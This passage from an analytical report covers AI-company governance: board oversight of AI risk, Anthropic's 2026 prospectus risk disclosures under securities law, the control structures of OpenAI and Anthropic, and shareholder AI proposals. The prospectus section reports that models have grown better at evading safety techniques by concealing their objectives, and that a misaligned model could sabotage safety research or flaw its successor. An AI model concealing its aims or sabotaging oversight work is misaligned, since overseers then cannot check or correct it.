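| Profit from the contract | $100 million lost | Nothing lost |
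| Reactions of others | 25% chance of losing $400 million as contractors leave | 30% chance of losing $150 million as staff and customers leave |
| Serious misuse by this customer | No cost | 5% chance of losing $2 billion |
| Expected cost | $200 million | $145 million |

Accepting looks $55 million cheaper if the chance of serious misuse is 5%. At 8%, the expected cost of accepting rises to $205 million and refusing becomes slightly cheaper. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within three percentage points, so the directors cannot decide from the table alone, but they can use it to see which assumption matters most. They might also refuse because a $2 billion loss would bankrupt the company, or because they think the use is wrong and would damage the business in ways the table leaves out. A court will not check their arithmetic, but it may look for evidence that they considered the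 question.

Companies can also follow a published standard. Meson recommends the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The framework is voluntary, but Texas gives companies that follow it a legal defence under its AI law. Meson expects courts to use it as a measure of reasonable care, though few if any have cited it by name. Following it would help show good faith, but the board would still need reports, because a company can have excellent procedures that its directors never hear about.

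Few boards seem to have taken even the first of these steps. Sneider reports that 27% have formally added AI governance to a committee's charter, though this figure is second-hand. According to Meson, IBM found that 63% of organisations have no AI governance policy or are still writing one. But a McKinsey survey cited by Akin found that 88% of companies use AI in at least one part of their business.

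These surveys mostly cover companies that use AI, and for many of them AI is not a central risk, so the low figures are less alarming than they look. The surveys also measure what companies have put in writing, which does not show whether boards oversee risk in practice. Boeing's audit committee, for example, had "risk" in its charter throughout the development of the 737 MAX. A more useful survey would count how many AI developers' boards have read an incident report in the past year, and how many have changed a decision because of one.

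## What Anthropic told investors before its stock-market listing

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, eight months after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models. The company was still fighting the government in court, and its chief executive thought its technology might destroy humanity. The section on risks would take most people nearly five hours to read. It has 69,800 words, about 30% of the filing, as Chakravorti notes.

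Much of that length comes from securities law, which makes leaving out a risk far more dangerous for a company than including an unnecessary one.

### What counts as material

The Supreme Court set the test for materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), which concerned what a company had to tell shareholders before a takeover vote. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an omitted fact, that means disclosing it would have significantly changed the "total mix" of information available. The justices rejected a looser test covering anything an investor *might* find important because they feared managers would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

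Many of Anthropic's risks are events that may never happen. The US Supreme Court dealt with uncertain events in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). A company had publicly denied that it was in merger talks, and some shareholders sold their shares before it announced a merger at a higher price. The Court ruled that merger talks can be material even before the two sides agree on the main terms, depending on how probable the event is and how much it would matter to the company.

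This is why a small contract can still be material. Suppose that, besides ending a contract worth at most $100 million a year, the Pentagon dispute created a 5% chance of losing customers who provided 10% of Anthropic's revenue. Annualised revenue was about $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the expected loss would be $340 million a year, more than three times the value of the contract. Judges don't apply a formula like this mechanically, and there is no percentage below which a fact is automatically immaterial. In 1999 the SEC's staff warned companies against relying on a 5% rule of thumb for errors in their accounts.

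By the same reasoning, almost any catastrophe is material. A shareholder can lose no more than the price of the share, so a 1% chance that an accident destroys the company is an expected loss of 83 cents on an $83 share, or $15 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion. Other people's losses have no such limit, but they count under this test only if they are likely to cost shareholders money.

### What follows from an omission

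Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares sue if the registration statement (the filing that contains the prospectus) left out a material fact. SEC rules must have required that fact, or readers must have needed it to avoid being misled by the rest. Buyers do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. If the omission was material, the company has almost no defence except to show that something else caused some or all of the loss. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can also be liable, unless they prove that they investigated with reasonable care.

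Adding a few thousand words of warnings costs Anthropic almost nothing compared with the damages it could face for omitting an important fact. If its shares fell from $83 to $63 because investors learned of the omission, buyers could claim $20 a share. For the 1.127 billion shares in the public offering, that would come to about $22.5 billion, far more than the company earned in the third quarter.

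Investors have a harder time suing over what a company says after the listing. Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, they generally have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not breach the part of that rule on misleading statements. An omission breaches it only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

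A warning can be a half-truth if it describes something as possible when it has already happened. Cambridge Analytica had already misused Facebook users' data when Facebook told investors that outsiders could do so. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over that wording. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but then dismissed it without a decision, so the ruling still applies in the western states, including California, where Anthropic has its headquarters.

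Anthropic's October filing did not contain full results for the third quarter, when growth slowed, and some critics accused the company of hiding them. Mowshowitz disagreed, because the quarter had ended only 26 days before the filing and readers could work out the results from other figures. He expected the full numbers in a later amendment. Anthropic reported its third-quarter revenue and losses before it sold any shares.

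### The dispute with the government

Reuters saw a version of the prospectus on 2 October, before it was public. In it, Anthropic described Trump's order and the designation, and wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions attributable to these events", Business Standard reported. Anthropic added that an agency might change its view of the company or its technology, and that the government might restrict its models again, as it had in June.

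Deccan Chronicle reported that government contracts provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so the company is very unlikely to have meant that losing them would be material by itself. The larger danger was that commercial customers would leave. Anthropic's finance chief had told a court in March, in a sworn declaration, that this could cost billions of dollars. If Anthropic had then told investors that the dispute was trivial, anyone suing it could have quoted that declaration.

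Anthropic told investors that it "may experience material revenue losses." The word "may" needs checking after the Facebook ruling, because Anthropic had already lost some business, including half of a $10 million contract. But a $5 million loss is negligible for a company of its size, so the wording was fair unless Anthropic knew of far larger losses. It would have been misleading if, for example, a customer worth $2 billion a year had already left over the designation.

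Anthropic also warned of "significant reputational harm" regardless of who wins in court. Nolan reports that, according to the filing, customers might delay purchases, buy nothing, or demand extra protection in their contracts. Some buyers had already asked for such protection in March. A court victory would not undo the harm, since a customer who switched to a competitor in March has little reason to return because of a ruling 18 months later.

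The filing's passages on politics cover much more than the Pentagon. Stanciuc (2026) collected several of these passages from Politico and Axios in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. Anthropic wrote that its views on AI regulation and safety could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It warned that officials might investigate it, apply rules to it that they don't apply to similar rivals, treat it worse in contracting, or refuse visas to its staff. It also listed an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission and possible antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom.

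Anthropic disclosed past criticism as well as the risk of more, writing that its positions "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". It did not name these figures, although Trump had mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" in September.

The most useful part of this warning for investors may be that Anthropic said it expected to keep supporting political groups and speaking publicly on AI policy. Investors who think this advocacy wastes shareholders' money were told about it before they bought shares, so they would find it hard to claim later that the company had concealed it.

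### Safety decisions that cost money

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Shareholders should therefore expect Anthropic at times to turn down a profitable contract or delay a model for safety reasons.

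How often it would do so is harder to tell. Before the filing appeared, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to look for anything on whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models. Mowshowitz's close reading of the filing suggests that they did not get a strong commitment. He thought Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He wrote that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry did too.

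That position is defensible, since a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful rival. But it also means that shareholders face less financial risk, and everyone else gets less protection, than the cover might suggest. Most of Anthropic's known decisions to give up revenue concerned customers, such as the Pentagon or companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. An investor could reasonably use the cost of those decisions, several hundred million dollars, as a rough guide. Holding back a flagship model for six months would cost far more, and there is much less evidence about how likely that is.

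### Catastrophe and insurance

Anthropic acknowledged that people inside the company also worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or even human extinction. Nolan describes the main ways this might happen. Criminals could use the models to write malware or attack infrastructure or, more seriously, misuse them in biology. Models that work with little supervision could also "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

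Some of the warnings concern Anthropic's own operations. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could sabotage that work or introduce flaws into the next model. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, sometimes by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

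Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and he says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The plan therefore requires Anthropic to rely increasingly on systems that it says are becoming harder to check. This should worry an investor more than a general statement about extinction, because Anthropic would have to give up its main strategy to reduce this risk by doing less of the risky activity.

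Insurance is unlikely to help much. Insurers' doubts about AI had already led to exclusions for ordinary claims, such as defamation. Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more damage than any one insurer, or perhaps all insurers together, could pay for. Once the company had spent its own money, the remaining loss would fall on the people harmed, or on governments that chose to compensate them.

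Chakravorti criticises the filing for mentioning overreliance on AI only once, in passing, and never mentioning deskilling, in which people lose abilities because a machine does the work for them. He gives the example of a Polish doctor who became less skilled after relying on an algorithm. Section 11 probably gives investors no claim over this omission, because the harm falls mainly on doctors and patients. Anthropic could still lose revenue if hospitals cancelled their subscriptions after finding that checking the AI took up most of the time it saved.

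### Useful information or legal protection

Nolan called the filing "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company going public. An expert interviewed in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* said, "This is not an ordinary technology risk." Mowshowitz, however, called prospectuses in general "mostly repetitious boilerplate" and thought this one mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. These judgments are compatible, because Anthropic was much franker than a typical company selling shares but much less frank than Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

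A sceptic would point out that the lawyers who draft a prospectus are trying to prevent lawsuits. If any of the listed risks occurs, Anthropic can say that it warned buyers. Readers learn little from a list that covers nearly everything, because they cannot tell which risks worry the directors most. SEC rules require a summary if the risk section is longer than 15 pages, and Anthropic's was more than 90 pages long.

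A company protects itself better with specific warnings than with general ones. Congress gave listed companies a safe harbour for forecasts that come with proper warnings, but it doesn't cover initial public offerings. A separate doctrine developed by the courts can protect a company in an offering, but only if its warnings address the particular risk. A lawyer protecting Anthropic would therefore have told it to describe the Pentagon dispute in detail, which an investor would also have wanted.

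Some of the disclosures could also hurt Anthropic's business. A bank considering Claude can now read that Anthropic's models have become better at concealing their objectives, and competitors can quote that sentence in sales meetings. Anthropic also warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Investors can reasonably believe an admission like that because a company has little reason to invent it.

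One way to separate information from boilerplate is to ask whether a rival could use the same sentence with only the name changed:

| Warning | Could a rival use it? | Figure that would help an investor value the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue losses from the designation and the federal ban | No | Annual revenue from customers who left because of the dispute |
| Backlash over positions on AI safety | Only partly | Cost of the inquiries, and sales lost to delays |
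| Models that conceal their objectives | Yes | How often this happens in tests, and whether the rate is rising |
| A catastrophe too large to insure | Yes | How much cover the company has |

By this test, the warnings about the government are the most informative about Anthropic in particular. The warnings about catastrophe apply to the whole industry, so they give an investor a reason to own less AI stock but little help in choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI. None of the quoted warnings includes a probability or an amount, so an investor would have to estimate both to apply the *Basic* test.

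### What investors paid

On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would sell its shares at $83 each, above the range its banks had proposed. The price implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) reported that the public offering had raised $93.5 billion, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and the rest went to existing shareholders who sold shares. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price.

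The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The banks had an option to buy 147 million extra shares at $83. Banks usually sell such shares to investors in advance, and if the market price falls below the offer price, they buy the shares back in the market and leave the option unused. Anthropic's banks had used the whole option by the morning of 20 November, which suggests that the price did not fall below the offer price on the first day.

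The offering price of $83 a share is weak evidence that investors read about the Pentagon and the end of humanity and considered both risks small, partly because the people who set it were unusually keen buyers. The public offering covered only about 6% of the company, so Anthropic only had to find buyers for a small fraction of its shares at that price. Anyone who thought the risks made the shares worth $50 didn't buy, and couldn't easily bet against them before trading began. Until then, investors who wanted to own a leading AI developer had few ways to do so on the stock market.

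The private buyers also had other motives. Nvidia, Broadcom and several of the others make chips or related equipment, and Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing, so they benefit if Anthropic has more money to spend on their products. Their $26 billion is poor evidence of how an independent investor would judge the risks.

A price above the range also means less than it seems to. Anthropic left the range blank in October, so the banks chose it later, during a sharp fall in AI shares. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November. Cautious banks may have set a low range that was easier to exceed. Morningstar had mentioned reports that Anthropic was aiming for $2 trillion. The final valuation was a quarter below that, so an investor could call the price a triumph or a disappointment, depending on whether they compared it with the range or the reported target.

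The main problem is that a share price combines everything investors know. Suppose they thought there was a 20% chance that government hostility would reduce Anthropic's value by 10%. They would have paid 2% less, which at this valuation is $30 billion, or 300 times the average annual ceiling of the Pentagon contract. Nobody could see that discount in the offering price, because a slightly better forecast of revenue growth would cancel it out. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's implied value on prediction markets fell by about 4% when the news of slower growth came out in October, and he thought investors had already expected most of the bad news.

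At $83, investors paid about 22 times annualised third-quarter revenue, close to the 21 times they had paid in May. They evidently paid mainly for growth. They could have been more worried about politics in November than in May, with greater optimism about the technology offsetting the effect on the multiple.

The risk of extinction is even harder to detect in a share price. If AI killed everyone, shareholders in every company would die, so investors have little financial reason to mark down Anthropic in particular for that risk, even if they consider it serious. The risk of a smaller catastrophe that bankrupted Anthropic but left its shareholders alive should affect the price much more.

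An event study requires an estimate of how a share normally moves with the market, and by 4 December Anthropic's shares had traded on only eleven days, too few to make one. A better test will come when the D.C. Circuit decides whether to rehear Anthropic's case. If no other important news comes out that day, the abnormal return will give a rough estimate of how much the decision changed investors' view of the company's value. It will reflect only the unexpected part of the decision, because the price will already include the chance investors gave to a rehearing.

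## Who can give up revenue for safety at OpenAI and Anthropic

People who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 got almost no say in running the company. Anthropic designed its shares this way partly so that its leaders could turn down money for safety reasons without shareholders stopping them. OpenAI had tried a different design with a similar aim, but in November 2023 its board lost control of the company within five days, even though it held all the formal votes.

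### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing, and capped investors' returns. The non-profit's board kept full control, and its duty was to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. Investors had no vote, and OpenAI warned them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive, and removed him from the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave few details. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed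 about $13 billion to OpenAI, found out minutes before the public did.

Microsoft had no board seat, but it supplied OpenAI's computing, and by Monday it had offered to hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research lab and was willing to take the rest of the staff too. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever himself, signed a letter threatening to follow Altman unless the directors resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Several investors pressed for Altman's return, and some considered suing.

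The directors could have held out. According to the employees' letter, they had told managers that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". But then OpenAI would probably have lost almost all its staff, and its researchers would have done the same work at Microsoft, whose board had no duty to OpenAI's mission. So even a director who cared only about safety could reasonably have given in.

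Late on 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors. The old board used its votes to win some concessions. Altman accepted an outside investigation and did not regain his board seat until March 2024. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

The evidence is mixed on whether this crisis was a contest between safety and profit, as people often describe it. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated, concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted over product safety, the pace of development or finances. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, among other things. Either way, the directors were not turning down revenue. If they had been, employees and investors would have had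 even stronger financial reasons to resist.

### What OpenAI's restructuring changed

In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap on returns and turned its business into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, worth roughly $130 billion, and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors had the rest. The foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them at any time, even though its initial stake was slightly smaller than Microsoft's.

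OpenAI had first planned to take control away from the non-profit. It dropped that idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. They allowed the final version on conditions that included the following:

- On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
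- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on OpenAI Group's board, but he can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must be people who do not sit on OpenAI Group's board.
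- OpenAI Group must tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

On paper, the first condition is unusually strong. Delaware law asks directors of a public benefit corporation to balance profit against other interests, but this condition bars them from considering profit at all on safety matters. A lot depends on who decides whether something is a safety matter. A board could in good faith classify a military contract as a business decision with some safety aspects and then weigh the revenue.

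The foundation may also find it hard to act as an independent check. At first, all its directors except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves. The foundation's charitable spending depends on the value of its shares, too. With a 26% stake, it loses $260 million for every $1 billion that a safety decision takes off OpenAI's value.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the committee uses its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in late 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until safeguards were in place, but declined to say whether it had ever done so. It is also unclear whether the committee could block a contract for a model that OpenAI has already released.

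If the foundation dismissed Altman again, employees could still leave and a cloud company could still hire them. The main difference from 2023 is that two state officials could take OpenAI to court for breaking its commitments.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic has no charity above it. Instead, it divides voting rights among several groups, mostly through shares that carry no right to profits. This table draws on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus and on Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*:

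| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders, Founder LLC | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors | No |
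| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, chooses four of the company's seven directors. Holders of Class A and Class F shares together elect the other three. That election is a general matter, as are shareholder proposals. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company but cannot vote on any of the directors.

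#### The trust

Anthropic's original design gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to elect directors in stages, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust has been able to elect four directors since February 2026.

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. Four of the five seats are filled, by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety, which supports Mowshowitz's view that the trust looks like a general good-governance body. But the trust chooses directors and does not test models, so broad experience may be more useful than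 technical skill.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trust has no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. Before appointing a new trustee, the trustees must notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Stock exchanges usually require nominating committees to consist only of independent directors. Nasdaq exempts Anthropic because the trust controls its board, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. The committee cannot veto trustees, but management learns in advance who may soon be choosing the directors who oversee it.

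#### The founders

*Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how Founder LLC votes. If no four agree, the Class F share follows the split among Class A shares, so ordinary shareholders could decide the outcome. Ordinary shareholders cannot otherwise win, even if they all vote against the founders. Issuing more shares doesn't dilute the founders' 50.1%, and a founder can give away 98% of their own shares and still have a say.

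The Class F share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. Anthropic would then split its board into three groups with three-year terms, so that an outsider could replace only about a third of the directors each year. The trust's share has no expiry date.

#### How founders and employees can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The employees' share of that power comes from their Class E stock. Before the filing, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) reported that Anthropic planned to use this stock to break ties on some corporate issues. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employees who leave for a rival lose the stock.

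This is easier to use than the earlier arrangements appear to have been. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, by AI Lab Watch, quotes an old charter in which one way to override the trust required 85% of the general voting power, not counting the trust's. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) says in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the charter in force just before the listing had no way to override the trust without its consent, but suspects that the trust's own agreement contained one.

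In effect, Anthropic has given a formal vote to the group that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. This may prevent a similar crisis, because trustees who lose the confidence of both founders and staff would probably lose a fight with them anyway. But it weakens the trust as a check on the founders, who run the company and can influence whom it hires. Employees with valuable shares may not want to support trustees who hold back a profitable model.

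### Who could reverse a refused contract

Suppose the government offers Anthropic a $200 million contract for all lawful purposes, and chief executive Dario Amodei refuses because he wants to keep a usage limit on autonomous weapons. Several groups might want to reverse his decision:

- **Management.** Amodei can change his mind and sign, unless the board has forbidden it.
- **The board.** With all seven directors voting, four can instruct him to sign or replace him. The three directors outside the trust's control are one vote short, so they would need at least one of the trust's directors.
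- **The trust.** It cannot vote on the contract, but it can replace its directors with people who want to sign. If the trustees decide this by majority, three of the current four must agree. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval, so the trust might be able to fill only three by itself.
- **The founders.** Four of the seven can change the three directors elected by general vote, which still leaves them one vote short on the board.
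- **Founders and employees together.** If the trust's directors insist on refusing, the founders can try to overrule the trust with the employees' support. This takes four of the seven founders plus the required Class E vote. Mowshowitz's summary doesn't give the size of that employee vote, which should be in the charter or the trust agreement that Anthropic filed with its prospectus.
- **Ordinary shareholders.** They can ask for a vote on a proposal, but four founders can defeat it. Even a successful proposal would usually not bind the board.

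Because one of the trust's board seats was empty in early October 2026, the board could have split three–three. The charter at the time let the chief executive break a tied vote, so Amodei could have prevailed.

At OpenAI, a majority of OpenAI Group's directors could reverse a refusal, and the foundation could replace them if they didn't. Microsoft and the other shareholders could only try to persuade them. So at both companies, a few people could reverse a refusal without having to ask the investors who would gain from the contract.

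### What a public benefit corporation must do

Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations. The law doesn't specify how their directors should weigh profit against the company's stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects. A decision meets the legal standard if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a choice that at least some people of sound judgment would approve. Each company must report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its purpose.

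Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of a company's shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, they can also sue if they own shares worth $2 million, if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, so many funds and some wealthy individuals could sue. OpenAI Group is not listed, and 2% of it was worth about $10 billion at the time of the restructuring, so very few investors could sue without joining others. A patient harmed by a model's advice could still sue over the injury but could not use this law to make either company put safety first.

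Delaware's courts appear never to have ruled on such a suit. The few public benefit corporations that are listed tend to be much smaller businesses, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. A shareholder who won would probably get little money, because Delaware law normally protects directors without conflicts of interest from paying damages for failing to balance these interests. The court might still order the company to change what it does.

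The status is therefore more useful for defending directors who choose safety than for making them choose it. Even that defence adds little in an ordinary contract dispute, because the business judgment rule already protects a conventional board that turns down a customer.

Public benefit corporation status could matter much more in a takeover. Directors of a conventional company who decide to sell it for cash generally have to seek the best price. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He argued that Musk's offer was too high for Twitter's directors to refuse, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could have considered users and the public as well as the price.

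OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general are easier for the public to rely on, because an elected official can enforce them without owning shares. Anthropic has made no comparable agreement with either attorney general.

### The boards and the Pentagon

Very little is public about what either board did in the 2026 Pentagon decisions. Amodei negotiated for Anthropic and announced its refusal in his own name. Anthropic has not said whether its directors voted on the two usage limits, whether they saw estimates of the possible losses, or whether the trustees gave any advice.

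When Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February, the trust's directors probably did not have a majority on the board. The trust appointed one of its four directors, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, only in April. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the trust with the refusal.

Altman negotiated OpenAI's agreement and its revision, and it is equally unclear whether the foundation or its safety committee reviewed either one. OpenAI reworked the contract three days after announcing it, which suggests that any review missed something important, but the board could also have approved the deal in principle and left the wording to managers. The committee had useful expertise, since its members in late 2025 included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who formerly ran the National Security Agency.

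The boards may well have discussed this in private. But the Pentagon dispute is not evidence that either company's governance structure worked, because the chief executives might have made the same choices at a conventional company.

### The price of insulating the people in charge

An insulated board can accept a loss that ordinary shareholders might punish. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story republished by Ya Libnan, reports that Anthropic's prospectus told investors its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with its "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests". As an example, the prospectus said that Anthropic does not build image and video models, even though they could sell well, because it would rather use the computing for research and safety. A shareholder who wanted the revenue from image models could not force Anthropic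 to build them.

Insulation need not be bad for investors. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders can most easily demand extra votes when investors are eager to buy shares, so the difference may reflect better businesses rather than better governance. The figures also don't measure safety.

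Outside shareholders bear most of the cost of a safety decision they cannot influence. Anthropic's seven founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, which together make up around 9% of the company. If refusing a contract lowered Anthropic's value by $10 billion, the founders would lose about $900 million and everyone else would lose $9.1 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would reduce their share of that loss to less than $200 million but leave their votes unchanged. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest.

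That arrangement helps if these people use their freedom for safety, because personal losses are less likely to sway them. But they also lose little if they are wrong, and neither company's voting rules require them to choose the safer option. They could favour speed because they enjoy the race or distrust their rivals. Mark Zuckerberg has had voting control of Meta since it went public, and for years the company resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns. Meta might have been safer if outside shareholders had held more votes.

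Voting rights also don't remove financial pressure, as OpenAI's directors learned from Microsoft. Anthropic had about $70.7 billion in commitments due in the 12 months after September 2026, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Google can make some of the money it has promised conditional on Anthropic's revenue, according to Rijo, and Zinner reports that $10 billion of its financing was still undrawn after the listing. If Anthropic refused enough contracts to miss a revenue target, Google, which has no vote, might not have to provide the money. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used its contractual rights to pressure Anthropic.

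Anthropic can probably withstand that kind of pressure for now. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, well over the amount due in those 12 months. Holding back a flagship model would be much harder if the company were short of cash or if hundreds of employees threatened to leave. An outside shareholder who thinks the founders have chosen badly can sell or put forward a proposal, but the founders have enough votes to defeat it.

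## What shareholders have asked for and how they voted

Shareholders in Alphabet and Meta are in much the same position as Anthropic's, because founders control most of the votes at those companies too. Investors in Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have mostly asked for reports on subjects ranging from false information produced by AI to military sales. No AI proposal won a majority in the first half of 2026, when most large American companies hold their annual meetings.

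### AI proposals since 2022

Shareholders were worried about government customers before ChatGPT appeared. In Amnesty International's *Saudi Arabia* (2022), a joint letter, human-rights groups urged Alphabet's shareholders to use their votes over Google's plan for a cloud data centre in that country. By 2025 shareholders of American companies had also filed proposals on weapons development, customers' use of AI for surveillance, training data and board oversight, according to Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*. Mishra works for the group that owns ISS, one of the two main firms that advise investors on how to vote.

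Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, the other main adviser.

The drop between 2025 and 2026 probably says more about which proposals reached the ballot than about investors changing their minds. Three proposals came up in both years, and their average support barely moved, from 14.1% to 13.6%. Several others got almost no votes in 2026 and pulled the overall average down. The table shows the main results:

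| Company and request | 2025 | 2026 | 2026, without founders' extra votes (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: report on the data used to develop AI | 12.3% | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: outside review of AI misinformation | | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: report on surveillance and targeting by governments | | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Alphabet: formal AI oversight by the audit committee | | 3.7% | 11.5% |
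| Alphabet: report on AI and water use | | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Meta: report on the data used to develop AI | 9.9% | 10.2% | 26% or more |
| Amazon: report on AI data centres and climate targets | 20.1% | 18.4% | |
| Amazon: a worker-oriented AI advisory council | | 0.001% | |
| Nvidia: report on emissions from the use of its products | | 18% | |
| Nvidia: report on the reasons for military sales | | No vote | |

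The Alphabet results for 2026 come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, and the Nvidia emissions result from Green Century's *Shareholders Call for NVIDIA to Report Carbon Costs of AI* (2026). The proposals on AI data came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group worried about AI companies training on personal or copyrighted material. At Alphabet, its proposals received about twice as much support as the proposal on surveillance and targeting.

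### Alphabet's Proposal 11

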